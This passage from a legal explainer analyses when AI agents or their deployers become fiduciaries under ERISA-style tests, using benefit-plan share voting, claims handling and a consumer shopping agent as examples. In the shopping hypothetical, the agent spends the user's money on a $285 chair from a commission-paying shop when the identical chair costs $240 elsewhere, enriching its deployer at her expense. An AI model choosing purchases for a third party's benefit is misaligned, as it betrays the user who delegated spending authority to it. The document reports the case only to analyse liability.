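The vendor's status could be different again for shareholder voting, which someone would have to handle if the plan owned company shares directly. The Department of Labor treats those voting rights as plan assets, and a firm that controls how a plan votes is a fiduciary for the votes. If the vendor's agent rebalanced by the 60/40 formula but voted the shares as it saw fit, the vendor would have a much weaker case that it was not a fiduciary for the voting than for the trades.

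### A shopping agent that earns commissions

A woman pays $10 a month for a shopping agent and lets it spend up to $300 on a purchase without asking her. Its deployer earns a 4% commission from some sellers, which it mentions in one sentence of the terms of service. She asks for a comfortable office chair. The agent finds a suitable one for $240 at a shop that pays no commission, and the same chair, with the same delivery and warranty, for $285 at a shop that does. It buys the $285 chair, so the deployer earns $11.40 and she pays $45 more than she had to.

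The act is choosing a seller and spending her money. ERISA doesn't apply, because there is no benefit plan. Senator Warner's bill would impose similar duties on some agents, but Congress hasn't passed it. A court could still find a fiduciary relationship on the facts, as Marks argues, but so far few facts support one. She bought a cheap subscription and asked for a chair, and the deployer made her no specific promises. Under current law the deployer is probably not a fiduciary, but confidence in that conclusion is moderate because the law on consumer agents is so new.

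A promise could reverse that. If the deployer had advertised an agent that "works only for you", and she had stopped comparing prices because of it, she would have a much better case that the deployer had undertaken to be loyal. She might not need fiduciary law, since the advertisement could also be deceptive.

If Congress or the courts extended ERISA's functional test to consumers, the answer would change, and the deployer would almost certainly be a fiduciary for the purchase. The buyer's request for a "comfortable" chair left the agent to choose which one, and she let it choose the shop too. No approval step applied because the price was under $300. The deployer would be exercising her delegated authority because it had set up the agent and arranged the commissions.

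Whether the deployer had breached its duty would depend on how many of ERISA's other rules applied along with the test. ERISA's ban on outside payments would generally rule out the commission. Under a milder rule, a court would ask whether the commission had influenced the choice. One overpriced chair is weak evidence of that, but an auditor could adapt the name-swapping test by rerunning 500 old requests through the agent without the commission data.

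Reducing the limit from $300 to $50 would reduce what she could lose on each purchase, but the agent would still be choosing for her. If she had named both the chair and the shop, the agent would have had nothing to choose, so the deployer would no longer be a fiduciary under the extended test, provided the consumer version left out ERISA's rule on asset control.

### Common mistakes

People often judge fiduciary status by product instead of by act, probably because companies buy and sell products. An employer wants a single answer about whether its claims agent makes the vendor a fiduciary, but even writing plan summaries involves more than one act. In June 2026, BenefitsLink carried a warning about vendors' AI tools that generate such summaries almost instantly. Preparing a draft is ministerial if somebody else decides what goes into it, while issuing the summary to workers is a fiduciary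 function, according to the Ninth Circuit. Handling hardship withdrawals from a 401(k) can also be either clerical or discretionary. An agent that checks a hospital bill against the plan's list of qualifying expenses is doing clerical work, but one that has to decide whether a worker's need is serious enough is using judgment. A contract that listed each thing the agent does, and who decides it, would be much more useful than one that described the whole product as advisory.

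Calling a system an "assistant" can lead to a related mistake, because the word suggests that someone else is in charge. In April 2026, the Department of Labor rejected this kind of reasoning for firms that advise investors on how to vote their shares. Its guidance covers these firms whatever they call themselves, and it cautions that written disclaimers are "not necessarily determinative". A label can also exaggerate a system's role. A vendor could sell the benefits chatbot as an "autonomous benefits agent" even though it only tells a worker that she can enroll on May 1.

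Control of assets is also easy to overlook. Someone who first asks whether an agent has discretion may stop after finding that it has none, and so miss the 7,000 claims the agent pays from a table and the $2.88 million trade. The employer can avoid this by asking for a list of every account the agent can reach and everything it can do there. The list should include rights that don't look like money, such as share votes.

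Finally, the size of a loss doesn't determine whether the step that caused it was discretionary. In *Livick v. Gillette* (2008), which the Ninth Circuit followed in *Bafford*, a human resources officer and an online estimator both overstated a worker's pension, and he turned down another job because of it. The First Circuit held that calculating the pension was ministerial, however much he lost through the mistake. An agent can also use discretion without making a mistake. If the claims agent reads the stroke patient's records and rightly approves her third week of rehabilitation, the administrator was a fiduciary for that decision too, even though she has no complaint.
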